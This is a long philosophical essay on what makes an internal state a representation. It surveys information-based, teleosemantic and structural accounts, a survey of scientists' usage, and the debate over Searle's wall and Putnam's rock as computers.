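| Level | What makes an internal state a representation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something, and not by coincidence | A heart rate that rises with excitement |
| 2. Usable | It holds information relevant to the system's goals, in a format that the system could use | Neural activity from which a simple decoder can read the kind of object in view |
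| 3. Used | It makes a difference to what the system does | Neural activity that affects a monkey's judgment about which way a field of dots is moving |

The information view is Level 1. What counts at Level 2 depends on the task and on who does the decoding. The texture of the walls is useless to a rat solving a maze but matters if the rat is looking for a place to climb out, and an encrypted file is usable only with the key. A state can meet the conditions for Level 2 without affecting behavior, so Level 3 research relies on experiments that change a state and observe what happens.

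Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they deny that each one simply adds a condition to the last. For example, a state that helps a mouse plan a route it has never taken may be usable without carrying information about anything present. But they say that people who want to explain how a system works typically look for more than information. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster to mark which level they thought about representations at and which level they published at. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers sometimes settle for Level 1 because it is easier to show.

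### How researchers apply the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how scientists use "represents" by giving them cases instead of asking for definitions. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online. 736 people completed the survey, and the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

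Participants read about fictional experiments on the fusiform face area, a part of the brain known for responding to faces. They then rated six descriptions of the brain's activity on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". According to the descriptions, the activity represented the stimuli, carried information about them, was about them, responded to them, processed them or identified them. Four studies presented different versions of the experiment:

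| What the study presented | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Activity in a single neuron or in a whole area | Made very little difference |
| Activity in response to faces only, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if only faces produced it; the effect for neuroscientists was not significant |
| Activity that merely correlated with faces, or that also had a function in a larger network | No evidence of an effect on "represents" |
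| A face area that responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the claim that it misrepresented the house |

A very large majority in all three groups agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists had to say whether a particular response represented a stimulus, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

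These results count against the information view as a description of how scientists talk. If "represents" just meant "carries information about", people who accepted one description should have accepted the other, but in the first three studies they rated the two differently. The reluctance to speak of misrepresentation supports the information view, because people who think of brain activity as a natural sign would be expected to show it. Favela and Machery draw this conclusion in a blog post, *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"*, and accuse researchers of confusing representations with natural signs. A reader commented that scientists may simply want more evidence before they say that a brain has made a mistake, and the reply conceded that the data cannot exclude this. The study also did not include AI researchers as a group,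 so it is only indirect evidence about machine learning.

Favela and Machery suggest that scientists should reform the concept of representation or perhaps stop using it. Richmond (2023) replies in a commentary that a concept can be useful without sorting things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, but asking them in a survey whether traffic is a fluid would miss the point of the model. "Represents" may similarly help neuroscientists choose models and questions. This is a good reply to the suggestion to stop using the concept, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether a given activation represents anything.

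### Too much information and no mistakes

On the information view, almost everything represents almost everything connected with it, because information is so common. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so a tree's age carries exactly as much information about its rings as the rings carry about its age. But nobody would say that the age represents the rings.

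A supporter can reply that information comes in degrees, so we need not treat all these connections as equally important. But in large networks it is hard even to tell which connections are real. Landau and Keren discuss the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a 2024 proposal that AI models become more alike internally as they improve because they are all approximating one underlying reality. Its supporters compared which inputs different models treated as similar. Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that such matches are more likely to arise by chance in larger models. When they corrected for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared, though some local agreement remained.

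The information view also has trouble with mistakes. A tree may fail to grow a ring in a very bad season and so have eleven rings at the age of twelve. A forester who counts them will get the age wrong, but it seems odd to say that the tree made a mistake. Dretske's definition does not allow false information. He compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. The graded measure allows a signal to be unreliable, but it does not measure whether the signal is correct. In the table of warning lights, the light that is always wrong carries a full bit. Baker and colleagues make the same point with glasses that swap left and right. Someone who has just put them on reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although her visual system carries as much information about the cup's location as before.

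If we say that twelve rings mean twelve years only under normal conditions, the missing ring counts as an error, but what the rings represent then depends on a standard of normality as well as on information. The related disjunction problem is to explain why a state that both dogs and distant foxes can cause should represent dogs instead of dogs-or-foxes.

Defenders of the permissive notion can answer that measurement doesn't require an account of error. An engineer can find out which of two layers retains more information about an object's position without deciding whether either layer could misrepresent it. This answer works for measurement, but it fails once someone wants to explain why a network made a particular mistake by saying that it misrepresented its input.

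The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017, in a passage that Yetman quotes, that researchers had begun to treat anything causally relevant to processing as a representation, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". He is largely right about the statement that a hidden layer is a representation, since this is true of nearly every layer in nearly every network and so explains nothing about any of them. But the claim that a layer carries half a bit of information about some property of the input is not vacuous, because it could easily be false.

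Yetman accepts the complaint and adds three conditions to carrying information. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable robust behavior related to the thing represented, and the state must play a causal role in that behavior. On this account, the map represents Toronto's streets, because a person can find her way with it, but it doesn't represent the factory's ink, which makes no difference to where she walks. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, but the account can rule out the ink only if at least one of them is necessary.

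## Views based on use, history and structural match

Yetman's extra conditions are about what a system does with the information it carries. Supporters of the use-and-history view and the structural view base their whole accounts of representation on this. Neither view requires anything like the digits in Block's adder.

### Functions and failure

The use-and-history view starts from the biological idea of a function. Pumping blood is a function of the heart, and the usual explanation is historical. Hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals have hearts now. A body part can also have a function it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joe's pineal gland, which may have the function of secreting melatonin even if damage makes this impossible, because selection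 favoured glands of that type for secreting it.

Functions offer a way to explain mistakes. In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium that does badly in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it follow magnetic north, which leads it down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up to their deaths. Dretske saw that this counts as a natural mistake, without an outside interpreter, only on some accounts of the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, they have misrepresented it. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they were accurate, and the bacteria were unlucky. Selection favoured both, since the bacteria reach the sediment by following the field. An appeal to function therefore makes room for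 error only if something determines which function the magnets have.

### Millikan's producers and consumers

The philosopher Ruth Millikan emphasizes what uses a representation more than what causes it. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that responds to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. They may be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the muscles that shoot out its tongue, or separate animals.

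One of Millikan's favourite examples is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, waggling along a straight run whose length and direction vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that follow the dance and fly out are the consumers. On Millikan's account, bees still respond to dances because doing so led earlier bees to nectar. What a dance represents depends on how dances had to correspond to the world for this to work. They had to follow a mapping rule that pairs each run with nectar at a particular distance and in a particular direction.

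If the flowers have died since the dancer left them, the dance is false. The other bees may still happen on food along the way, but not in the way that explains why bees respond to dances. The dance doesn't have to be reliable to count as a representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Millikan's theory requires only that representations matched the world often enough in the past for their consumers to benefit. A beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others of danger, and they dive for cover. Even if most slaps were false alarms, each would still represent danger.

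Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, counts bee dances among signals that, unlike ordinary statements, describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. The dance represents where the nectar is and sends the other bees there.

The mapping rule has much the same form as Block's correspondence condition. Suppose, for simplicity, that one second of waggling corresponds to one kilometre. A two-second run then maps to nectar two kilometres away, and a three-second run maps to nectar three kilometres away. Adding a second to the run and then interpreting it gives the same place as interpreting the original run and then adding a kilometre. The adder turns one set of numerals into another, but no bee has to turn a two-second run into a three-second one, because we are only comparing two possible dances. A set of representations can therefore have this structure even if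 no system ever transforms one of them into another.

### Shea's account of tasks

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps the emphasis on function but does not require a dedicated consumer, since the parts of a brain are often too interconnected to separate one out. On his account, the system must have what he calls a task function, and it must perform the task by relying on internal states that stand in some useful relation to the world.

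A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process has stabilized. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the closing isn't robust, but if the plant also responds to changes in light, it barely is. An outcome is stabilized if natural selection or learning has favoured it, or if it has helped the individual to survive. For example, a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile has acquired a task function that doesn't depend on the evolution of clapping. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function.

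The useful relation may be a correlation. Shea's definition is much less demanding than Dretske's requirement of certainty. The fact that a is F carries correlational information about whether b is G if and only if

P(b is G | a is F) ≠ P(b is G)

The warning light that is right 90% of the time passes this test, because seeing it on raises the probability that the valve is open from 0.5 to 0.9. The light that is always wrong also passes, because seeing it on lowers the probability to 0. Correlation alone therefore does not determine which light is in error, so the task is needed as well.

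Suppose the light that is always wrong is one of several inputs to a controller that should run a pump only while the valve is open. Engineers who don't know about the fault adjust the controller by trial and error until the pump runs at the right times. The controller now uses a dark light as a sign that the valve is open, which explains why it succeeds. On Shea's account, the dark light represents an open valve. If someone then repairs the light, it will be dark when the valve is closed, and the pump will start running at the wrong times. The repaired light misrepresents the valve to the controller, even though it is now accurate according to its label.

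Shea thinks that the main use of representation in explanations of behaviour is to show why a system succeeds when it represents something correctly and fails when it misrepresents something. Calling a rifle's firing pin a representation of the trigger adds no explanation of this kind. The pin moves when the trigger moves, and we can already explain everything the rifle does by describing how one part pushes another.

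Some critics find the account too generous. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that it credits very simple systems with representations. He argued that real representation requires an internal model that a system can use when the thing modelled is absent. In a reply to critics, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea compares representation to the structures described by general relativity, which exist on Earth even though nobody needs them to calculate a cannonball's path. He argues that simple systems can likewise have representations even when we can explain their behaviour without mentioning any.

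This reply is consistent, but it weakens the best argument for the account, which is that it shows why content helps to explain behaviour. Shea accepts that in some of the simplest cases content helps very little. But he does not credit every robust system with representations. A frog with its brain destroyed can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body. It may do this with a collection of direct reflexes, in which case it achieves a robust outcome without representing anything.

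### The swamp brain

In a thought experiment about what history contributes, Block imagines that particles in a swamp come together by chance and form a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of your brain. If someone connected it to suitable inputs and outputs and gave it an arithmetic problem, it would answer as well as you would. Block says it is arguably intelligent, because it has many of the same capacities as your brain.

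Suppose that both brains go through the process that, in your case, is thinking that Bernini vandalized the Pantheon. Block supposes that it would feel the same to both. But no information about Bernini or the Pantheon has ever reached the swamp brain, so even if it could speak, its words would not be about either of them. Block concludes that intelligence is "future oriented", because it depends on what a system can do, whereas whether a system's states are about anything depends partly on its past. He adds that philosophers disagree about how much aboutness also depends on what the system can do, for instance whether thinking about something requires being able to keep track of it.

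When the swamp brain does a sum, its states change in the same way as yours, so any mapping under which your states mirror addition works equally well for the swamp brain. If Block is right to doubt that the swamp brain's states are about anything, then meeting the correspondence condition is not enough for original content.

Many people have the opposite intuition about a better-known case. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an accidental duplicate of his whole body. Swampman would make noises that Davidson's friends found witty and interesting, but theories that base content on a history of selection imply that he would have no beliefs. Millikan and Karen Neander, who defend such theories, reply that intuition is a poor guide here. Water has to be H₂O, given what water is, even though in 1700 it was natural to think that it could be something else. They say that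 thoughts likewise have to have a history, even if it is natural to think that they could lack one. The comparison shows that the intuition could be wrong, but chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O, and it is less clear what would count as such evidence about thoughts.

The philosopher Bence Nanay avoids the problem by dropping history. On his view, a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Shea objects to forward-looking accounts of this kind because almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances. Such an account then needs history to specify which circumstances count.

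In a different reply, Shea imagines an earthquake that accidentally assembles a device in an engineer's workshop. The device travels along the bench and always stops at the same spot. At first, nothing makes stopping there a success. If a random event changed its stopping place, we could call this a failure at the old task or a success at a new one. But if there is a power source at the original spot and the device has recharged there a few times, its visits help explain why it is still running, so stopping anywhere else is now a failure.

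Shea applies the same reasoning to two swamp macaques. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first come into existence, there is no real sense in which one reaches correctly and the other incorrectly. After a while, the first monkey has learned from its reaching and survived partly because of it, and the second has not. So a duplicate with no history would soon acquire functions, one by one, as it interacted with its surroundings. Shea still has to accept that it represents nothing at first, but this is easier to believe than that it would represent nothing after a lifetime of learning.

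This reply is compatible with what Block says, because aboutness still requires a past, though a very short one. But an afternoon spent catching grapes would not enable the swamp brain to represent Bernini. Shea does not explain what would, because he limits his account to simple unconscious representations and sets beliefs aside.

### Maps and place cells

On a map at a scale of one centimetre to ten kilometres, the dots for Cardiff and Swansea might be 6.5 centimetres apart because the cities are 65 kilometres apart. The map is useful because relations among the dots match relations among the places. Shea defines such a match, which he calls a structural correspondence, in a way that also covers things that look nothing like maps. In the notation used for Block's account, it requires that

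V(a, b) if and only if H(I(a), I(b)), for all vehicles a and b in the collection

where

- V is a relation between vehicles, such as being within 5 centimetres of each other on the map
- H is a relation between things, such as being within 50 kilometres of each other
- I is the mapping from vehicles to things, here from dots to cities.

The standard biological example is the rat. As Richmond recounts in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, scientists had suspected since the 1940s that animals navigate with some kind of internal map. In the 1970s they found what seemed to be part of it in the hippocampus, where certain cells, called place cells, respond selectively to particular locations.

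On Shea's reading of the later research, the cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another as the rat explores. Before the rat sets off, its place cells become active in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and it takes the route whose sequence finishes soonest. In the definition, V holds between two cells when one activates the other, and H holds between two places when they are close together. The rat finds a short route because the two relations match.

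Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, list four conditions for this kind of representation:

- its structure corresponds to something relevant to the task
- the correspondence guides what the system does
- the system can use it "offline", when it is not dealing directly with the thing represented
- the system can detect a mismatch.

Suppose an experimenter puts a barrier across the rat's shortest route. If the cells for the places on either side still activate each other, the rat will head for the barrier. Its map is wrong, which explains why it fails. The connections can then change so that the rat does better next time.

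The philosopher Elisabeth Camp showed that much of the evidence about place cells fits other designs. Shea compares three designs she described. In the first, the rat's brain keeps a list of pairs of places the rat has travelled between, and each entry is like a short sentence. In the second, the brain works out a route by running through a chain of cells and relies on how long each step takes. In the third, activity spreads through a single large pattern that covers much of the rat's surroundings. Shea accepts that the list would not be a structural representation and that only the large pattern should be called a "cognitive map". A rat could therefore reach its food using something like symbols or something like a map, just as Block's two multipliers reach the same answers using different programs.

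Shea concedes to Krakauer that researchers have not conclusively shown that these place-cell sequences cause the rat's choice of route. Richmond notes a debate about whether place cells represent the rat's current location or the direction it intends to move.

### How close this comes to Block's condition

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and his co-author Adam King call a representation a "functioning homomorphism", meaning a structural match that a system uses. The match is very close to the correspondence condition. Shea notes that his definition extends from relations to operations, and for an adder the two conditions nearly coincide. Let V(a, b) mean that the machine turns a into b, and let H(x, y) mean that y is the sum of the pair x. If V(a, b) always implies H(I(a), I(b)), then whatever the machine produces from a denotes the sum of the numbers that a denotes. This is the correspondence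 condition, I(t(a)) = f(I(a)). The converse fails for the adder, because '1' also denotes the sum of 0 and 1, but the machine produces '01'.

The accounts differ more over where the matching structure is. The binary numerals '1' and '10' are related as one and two are only by convention, so the adder matches arithmetic in how it turns some numerals into others. The distances between dots on a map correspond to the distances between places before anyone uses the map.

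The structural view also needs the word "functioning", because a match is easy to find. In Shea's example, vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes. We can define a relation between the calls that matches this order just by listing the right pairs. But no monkey responds to this relation, so it represents nothing. Shea therefore requires that the system's processing be sensitive to V and that H matter to its tasks.

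Block's condition excludes accidental matches in another way, by covering every possible input, but it does not require addition to matter to the machine.

### Analogue representation

The philosopher Corey Maley holds that a representation is analogue when some physical quantity in the vehicle increases or decreases along with the quantity it represents. The height of the mercury in a thermometer, for example, rises with the temperature, whereas a numeral is related to its number only by convention. An analogue vehicle need not vary smoothly on his view. The second hand of a clock may move in ticks, but its angle still grows with the number of seconds.

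Block's voltages are not analogue in this sense. The calculator's row for five is 4, 7 and 4 volts, which total 15, while its row for four is 4, 7 and 7 volts, which total 18, so the smaller number has the higher total. An engineer therefore cannot compare two numbers by their total voltages in the way that anyone can compare two temperatures by the heights of two columns of mercury.

Brains may also use analogue representations. In Shea's example, activity in a group of cells might increase linearly with the quantity it represents. He does not count this alone as a structural representation. A relation between two levels of activity would also have to represent a relation between two quantities, and the system would have to use that relation between activity levels. A thermometer's reading is therefore analogue but not a structural representation.

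### Objections to structural accounts

The structural view may not exclude mere detectors, as philosophers hoped it would. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. The match also guides what the thermostat does. Marco Facchin argues that every detector has at least this much structure, and that a few can also work offline and respond to their own errors. If so, either those few detectors are representations or the four conditions are not enough.

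Lee and Calder offer several replies. Supporters could describe more exactly what kind of correspondence a map provides. They could say that the difference is one of degree, since a rat's map has many more relations to exploit than a metal strip does. Or they could accept that a few unusually sophisticated detectors do represent. The appeal to degree seems the most natural, because a map with only two dots is hardly better than a detector. But it means that there is no definite answer to whether some simple systems represent. Some people would accept that even a thermostat represents. Block mentions that the computer scientist John McCarthy credited thermostats with intentional states because they represent and control temperature.

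Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that only a whole animal can estimate, believe or represent, and that it makes no sense to say that parts of its brain do. Lee and Calder reply that a word can apply to wholes and parts in the same sense. For example, a planet rotates, and so do its atoms. This answers the claim that it must be nonsense to say brain cells represent, but someone still has to show that the cells do enough of what maps do to count as representing something.

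A harder objection is that structure alone does not determine what a map represents. People settle this for a printed map by using it to get around a certain region, but nobody uses the rat's place cells this way. Shea agrees that the relation between the cells corresponds to very many relations in the world. He picks out closeness between places because it is the one that explains how the rat gets its food. This is a good answer, but it means the structural view depends on the use-and-history view to determine what anything represents.

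Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that use and history can provide content either. They claim that biological functions account only for a relation between an animal and its surroundings that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that the objection combines two standards. Content must be capable of being true or false, and it must be intensional, so that representing something as water, for example, can differ from representing it as H₂O. Mann and Pain argue that the objection works only if theories based on function must meet both standards. It seems fair to require that a rat's map can be accurate or inaccurate, but it is much less obvious that the rat must be able to represent the same place under two descriptions.

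### What each account asks for

The table compares these accounts with the simple information view and Block's. A "yes" means that, on that account, the feature helps qualify a state as a representation. Shea, like Lee and Calder, allows that other states might qualify in other ways, but the strict symbol-function view does not. "Discrete" vehicles fall into separate types, as digits do. Block has two rows because he explains how a machine adds without claiming to explain how its states come to be about anything.

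| Account | Information | Use | History | Structural match | Discrete vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple information view | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Millikan | Not in her early statements | Yes, by a consumer | Yes, selection or learning | Yes, a mapping rule | No |
| Shea | Yes, or a structural match | Yes, in performing a task | Yes, even if recent, unless someone designed the system | Yes, or information | No |
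| Lee and Calder | No | Yes, in guiding action | No | Yes | No |
| Block on how a machine adds | No | Only the machine's own processing | No | Yes, between changes in symbols and sums | Yes, in his examples |
| Block on aboutness | Some past contact with the world | Left open | Yes, in part | Left open | Left open |
| Strict symbol-function view | No | Yes, processing as symbols | No | Yes, the correspondence condition | Yes |

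## The interpreter view: can anything be read as representing anything?

Structural matches are so easy to find that supporters of the structural view count a match as a representation only if a system exploits it. John Searle, who holds a strong form of the interpreter view, thinks that matches between physical processes and computer programs are just as easy to find, and that nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. If he is right, Block's account of the adder describes how people read certain circuits and cannot explain how a brain works when nobody is reading it.

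### Searle's wall

Searle set out the argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, and returned to it in a 1992 book. He starts from the idea that hardware doesn't matter, which Block regards as a strength of the computer model. Engineers can make an AND gate out of electrical switches or out of a cat and some mice. Searle finds this worrying. Carburettors can also be brass or steel, but they are defined by a physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. On the usual definition, something is a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states, and we can do that to any object.

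Searle concludes that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. The brain would then be a computer, but only in the sense that the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are computers too.

He expects that a stricter definition could exclude walls, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. But he does not think this would help, because syntax would still depend on an observer. He says we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would function as chairs only if someone used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would not be a computation until someone interpreted it as one.

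This argument goes further than Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which he imagined following a program for Chinese without understanding a word of it, to show that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. Block can accept much of that, since he agrees that computation alone does not produce aboutness. The later argument is about the symbols themselves. If it works, the voltages in an adder are not intrinsically '1's and '0's, let alone numbers. Searle was more cautious in an exchange in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, though somebody might.

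### Putnam's rock

Searle does not explain how to find WordStar in a wall. Hilary Putnam had already given a recipe for finding simpler programs, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers quotes the recipe at length before criticising it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. He follows it for seven minutes, but four are enough to show the idea.

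Putnam argues that an ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. So we can group all the states a rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01 as s₁, and those of the next three minutes as s₂, s₃ and s₄, without any overlap. We can then define two broader states, a and b. The rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁ or s₃, and in state b whenever it is in s₂ or s₄.

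| Minute beginning | Rock's physical state | Broader state | Automaton's state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |

If we interpret a as A and b as B, the rock has done what the automaton does. For an automaton that goes through A, B, C and then A again, we would group s₁ with s₄ instead. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton of this kind.

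Many readers object that "in s₁ or s₃" isn't a real state. Chalmers thinks this objection is hard to make precise, because no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states seems able to support it. "At 4 volts" also groups together countless different arrangements of electrons. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out the collections of physical states, and the collections themselves stay the same over time, so the states don't change their meaning.

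### What the wall would have done

Block replies to Searle with a smaller example. Suppose we treat two aspects of the wall at one moment as '0' and '1', and an aspect of it at the next moment as '1'. The wall has apparently computed 0 + 1 = 1. Block objects that the symbols must match the numbers in all the computations a device *could* have performed, as well as the one it did. This is why the correspondence condition covers every possible input.

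Block's test case is the exclusive-or gate, which outputs '1' only if its inputs differ. Suppose the left half of the wall is cool, which we call '0', and the right half is warm, which we call '1'. A moment later a certain brick is damp, which we call '1'; dry would have been '0'. So far the wall agrees with the gate. But if the '1' input were changed to '0', the gate would output '0'. For the wall to be this gate, the brick would have to have been dry if the right half had been cool as well. There is no reason to believe this, and the brick would presumably have been just as damp.

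If we defended the interpretation of the wall as an exclusive-or gate by saying that a damp brick means '0' whenever both halves are cool, the reader would have to do the gate's computation. Nobody could read the brick without first looking at the inputs and working out what the gate would output.

Chalmers finds the same fault in Putnam's rock. If a cloud had passed over at 12:02, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to none of the four collections, so its moves from a to b are not reliable. Putnam claimed that a mathematically omniscient being could deduce the rock's next state from its present one, but Chalmers points out that this being would also have to know every outside influence on the rock during the next minute. The rock also lacks anything that corresponds to rules the automaton never used, because Putnam's recipe matches only one run of the automaton. If the automaton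 has two further states, C and D, and a rule that C leads to D, the rock implements it only if it would go into a D state if it were ever in a C state.

Putnam had anticipated an objection about what would have happened in other circumstances. He replied that philosophers explain such claims by asking what happens in the possible situations most similar to the actual one, and that "similar" is hopelessly vague. Chalmers requires that whenever the system is in state a, however it got there, it goes into state b, and this requirement does not involve similarity. We expect the same generality of laws of nature, so a pattern in how objects fall that held only from 12:00 to 12:07 today would not count as a law of gravity.

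Some philosophers doubt that it matters what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions an argument from Tim Maudlin, who thought that blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could not change what the system is experiencing. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also rejects Chalmers's requirement. The doubt is reasonable for consciousness, which seems to depend on what is happening at the time, but much less persuasive for addition. A broken calculator that always shows 2 gives the right answer to 1 + 1, but nobody would say it had added the numbers.

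### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a rock might meet even the stricter demand, provided the automaton has no inputs. The rock needs a clock, which goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone leaves it. Radioactive decay might supply the clock, and a mark on the rock would serve as the dial.

Suppose that the automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in either of them, and between C and D if it starts in either of those. We can interpret the combined states of clock and dial like this:

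| | Clock in state 1 | Clock in state 2 | Clock in state 3 | Clock in state 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial in position 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial in position 2 | C | D | C | D |

The dial is in fact in position 1, so the rock never gets to C or D. But if the dial had been in position 2 when the clock was in state 1, the rock would have been in a C state, and the clock would have carried it into a D state. Every rule holds, including the ones that the rock never uses. (The clock has to go on for ever, or the rules fail at the end of the run. Chalmers thinks that many physical systems contain something suitable.)

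He does not find this result very worrying. An automaton without inputs can only go through a fixed sequence of states from wherever it starts, so it has very little structure for a physical system to match. The trick does not work for Block's gate, which has inputs, because the clock moves from one state to the next in the same way whether an input is '0' or '1'.

A more elaborate version does work for some automata with inputs. The system needs a dial and an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for each series of inputs it could receive. It must also give the right outputs, which rules out most rocks. For example, a simple device might output 0 whatever number it receives, while a complicated one works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input memory to the simple device, we can interpret its states so that it implements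 the complicated one. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but he thinks we must accept it as long as we treat each state of an automaton as a single unit.

This would be a problem for Block, who holds that two multipliers can give the same answers by different computations. He also describes an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a person could type during an hour's conversation. It would answer as well as his Aunt Bubbles, but he says it has "the intelligence of a jukebox". If a device needed only a good record of its inputs to run every program with the right outputs, there might be no difference between looking up an answer and working it out.

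### States with independent parts

Chalmers's solution is to use what he calls combinatorial state automata, whose states have parts. A state is a list of values, and the rules specify how the next value of each part depends on the current values of the others and on any inputs. To implement one of these automata, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and each part's value must depend only on what is happening in its region. Any combination of values and inputs would also have to lead to the combination that the rules require.

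This is much harder to fake, as a small example shows. Suppose the automaton has a left part and a right part, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, the right part keeps its value, and the left part becomes 1 if the two values differed and 0 if they were the same. If the left part starts at 0 and the right part at 1, the left part will go 0, 1, 0, 1.

Someone might try to interpret a rock as this automaton, where the rock has a clock in its left half and a dial in its right half. She interprets the clock's successive states as 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the dial's position as 1. What actually happens fits the rules, but the rules also require that the left part would have stayed at 0 if the right part had been 0 at the start. The clock would have gone into its second state whatever the dial's position, and she has interpreted that state as 1. She cannot interpret it as 0 for another dial position,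 because the value of the left part must depend only on the left half of the rock.

Some false implementations still satisfy Chalmers's definition. Every region could keep a complete record of what had been in all the regions, so that an interpreter could read any needed value from any one of them. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would soon be too large for the known universe. Chalmers still regards his definition as incomplete, because such a system would satisfy it without, in his view, really running the program. One fix he suggests is to require a single uniform mechanism behind each rule.

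The definition may also be too strict in requiring each part of a program's state to stay in one region of the machine, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. But if we drop the requirement of separate regions altogether, the parts can become mere labels for states of the whole system, and Putnam's trick becomes possible again. Chalmers leaves open how far we can relax the requirement. The problem extends beyond rocks, since with an unrestricted mapping we might also find almost any algorithm in a neural network.

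### The freedom that remains

Even under the strict definition, a system can implement several automata. Every object implements the trivial automaton that has one state and stays in it, and one computer can run several programs at once. So an observer can choose which automaton to talk about, but whether the system implements it is a matter of fact. Chalmers's condition is also purely formal. It determines whether a system has states that behave as A and B should, but not whether A stands for a number, a city or nothing, and it can't be used to choose between two equally good interpretations of the same gate.

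According to Block, Searle accepted in 1992 that a computer has to match the possible computations as well as the actual ones, but still denied that there is a fact about whether the brain is a computer. This was consistent, because he had already said that a stricter definition would not meet his deeper objection. Someone who buys a computer is the user who treats its states as symbols, and Searle asks who the user would be if the brain is a computer. How far a nail goes into a board depends on the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but the nail doesn't compute the distance. We could describe it as if it did, and Searle thinks the same is true of the visual system.

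Searle is right that a pattern can exist without anything using it, but a user need not be a person who understands the symbols. On Millikan's account, bees use a dance when they follow it and fly to the nectar, and in a brain one group of cells may use the activity of another group. The nail has no internal state that anything uses in this way. Searle could say that bees and brain cells only behave *as if* they were using symbols. But he also says that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone calls them pumps, and facts about what one part of a brain does with the states of another are not obviously different.

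Abbott (2019), in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, compares computers with light switches. In Abbott's view, a switch only changes the world in a way that we understand as the light being on or off, and a computer only performs operations that we understand as manipulating symbols. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because flipping the switch brightens the room whatever anyone understands by "on".

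### Horst on letters and conventions

Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, reaches a conclusion like Searle's by looking at ordinary symbols. The Latin letter P and the Greek letter rho can have the same shape. The practice of a community of writers makes an inscription one letter rather than the other, so no one could tell which it is by examining the ink alone.

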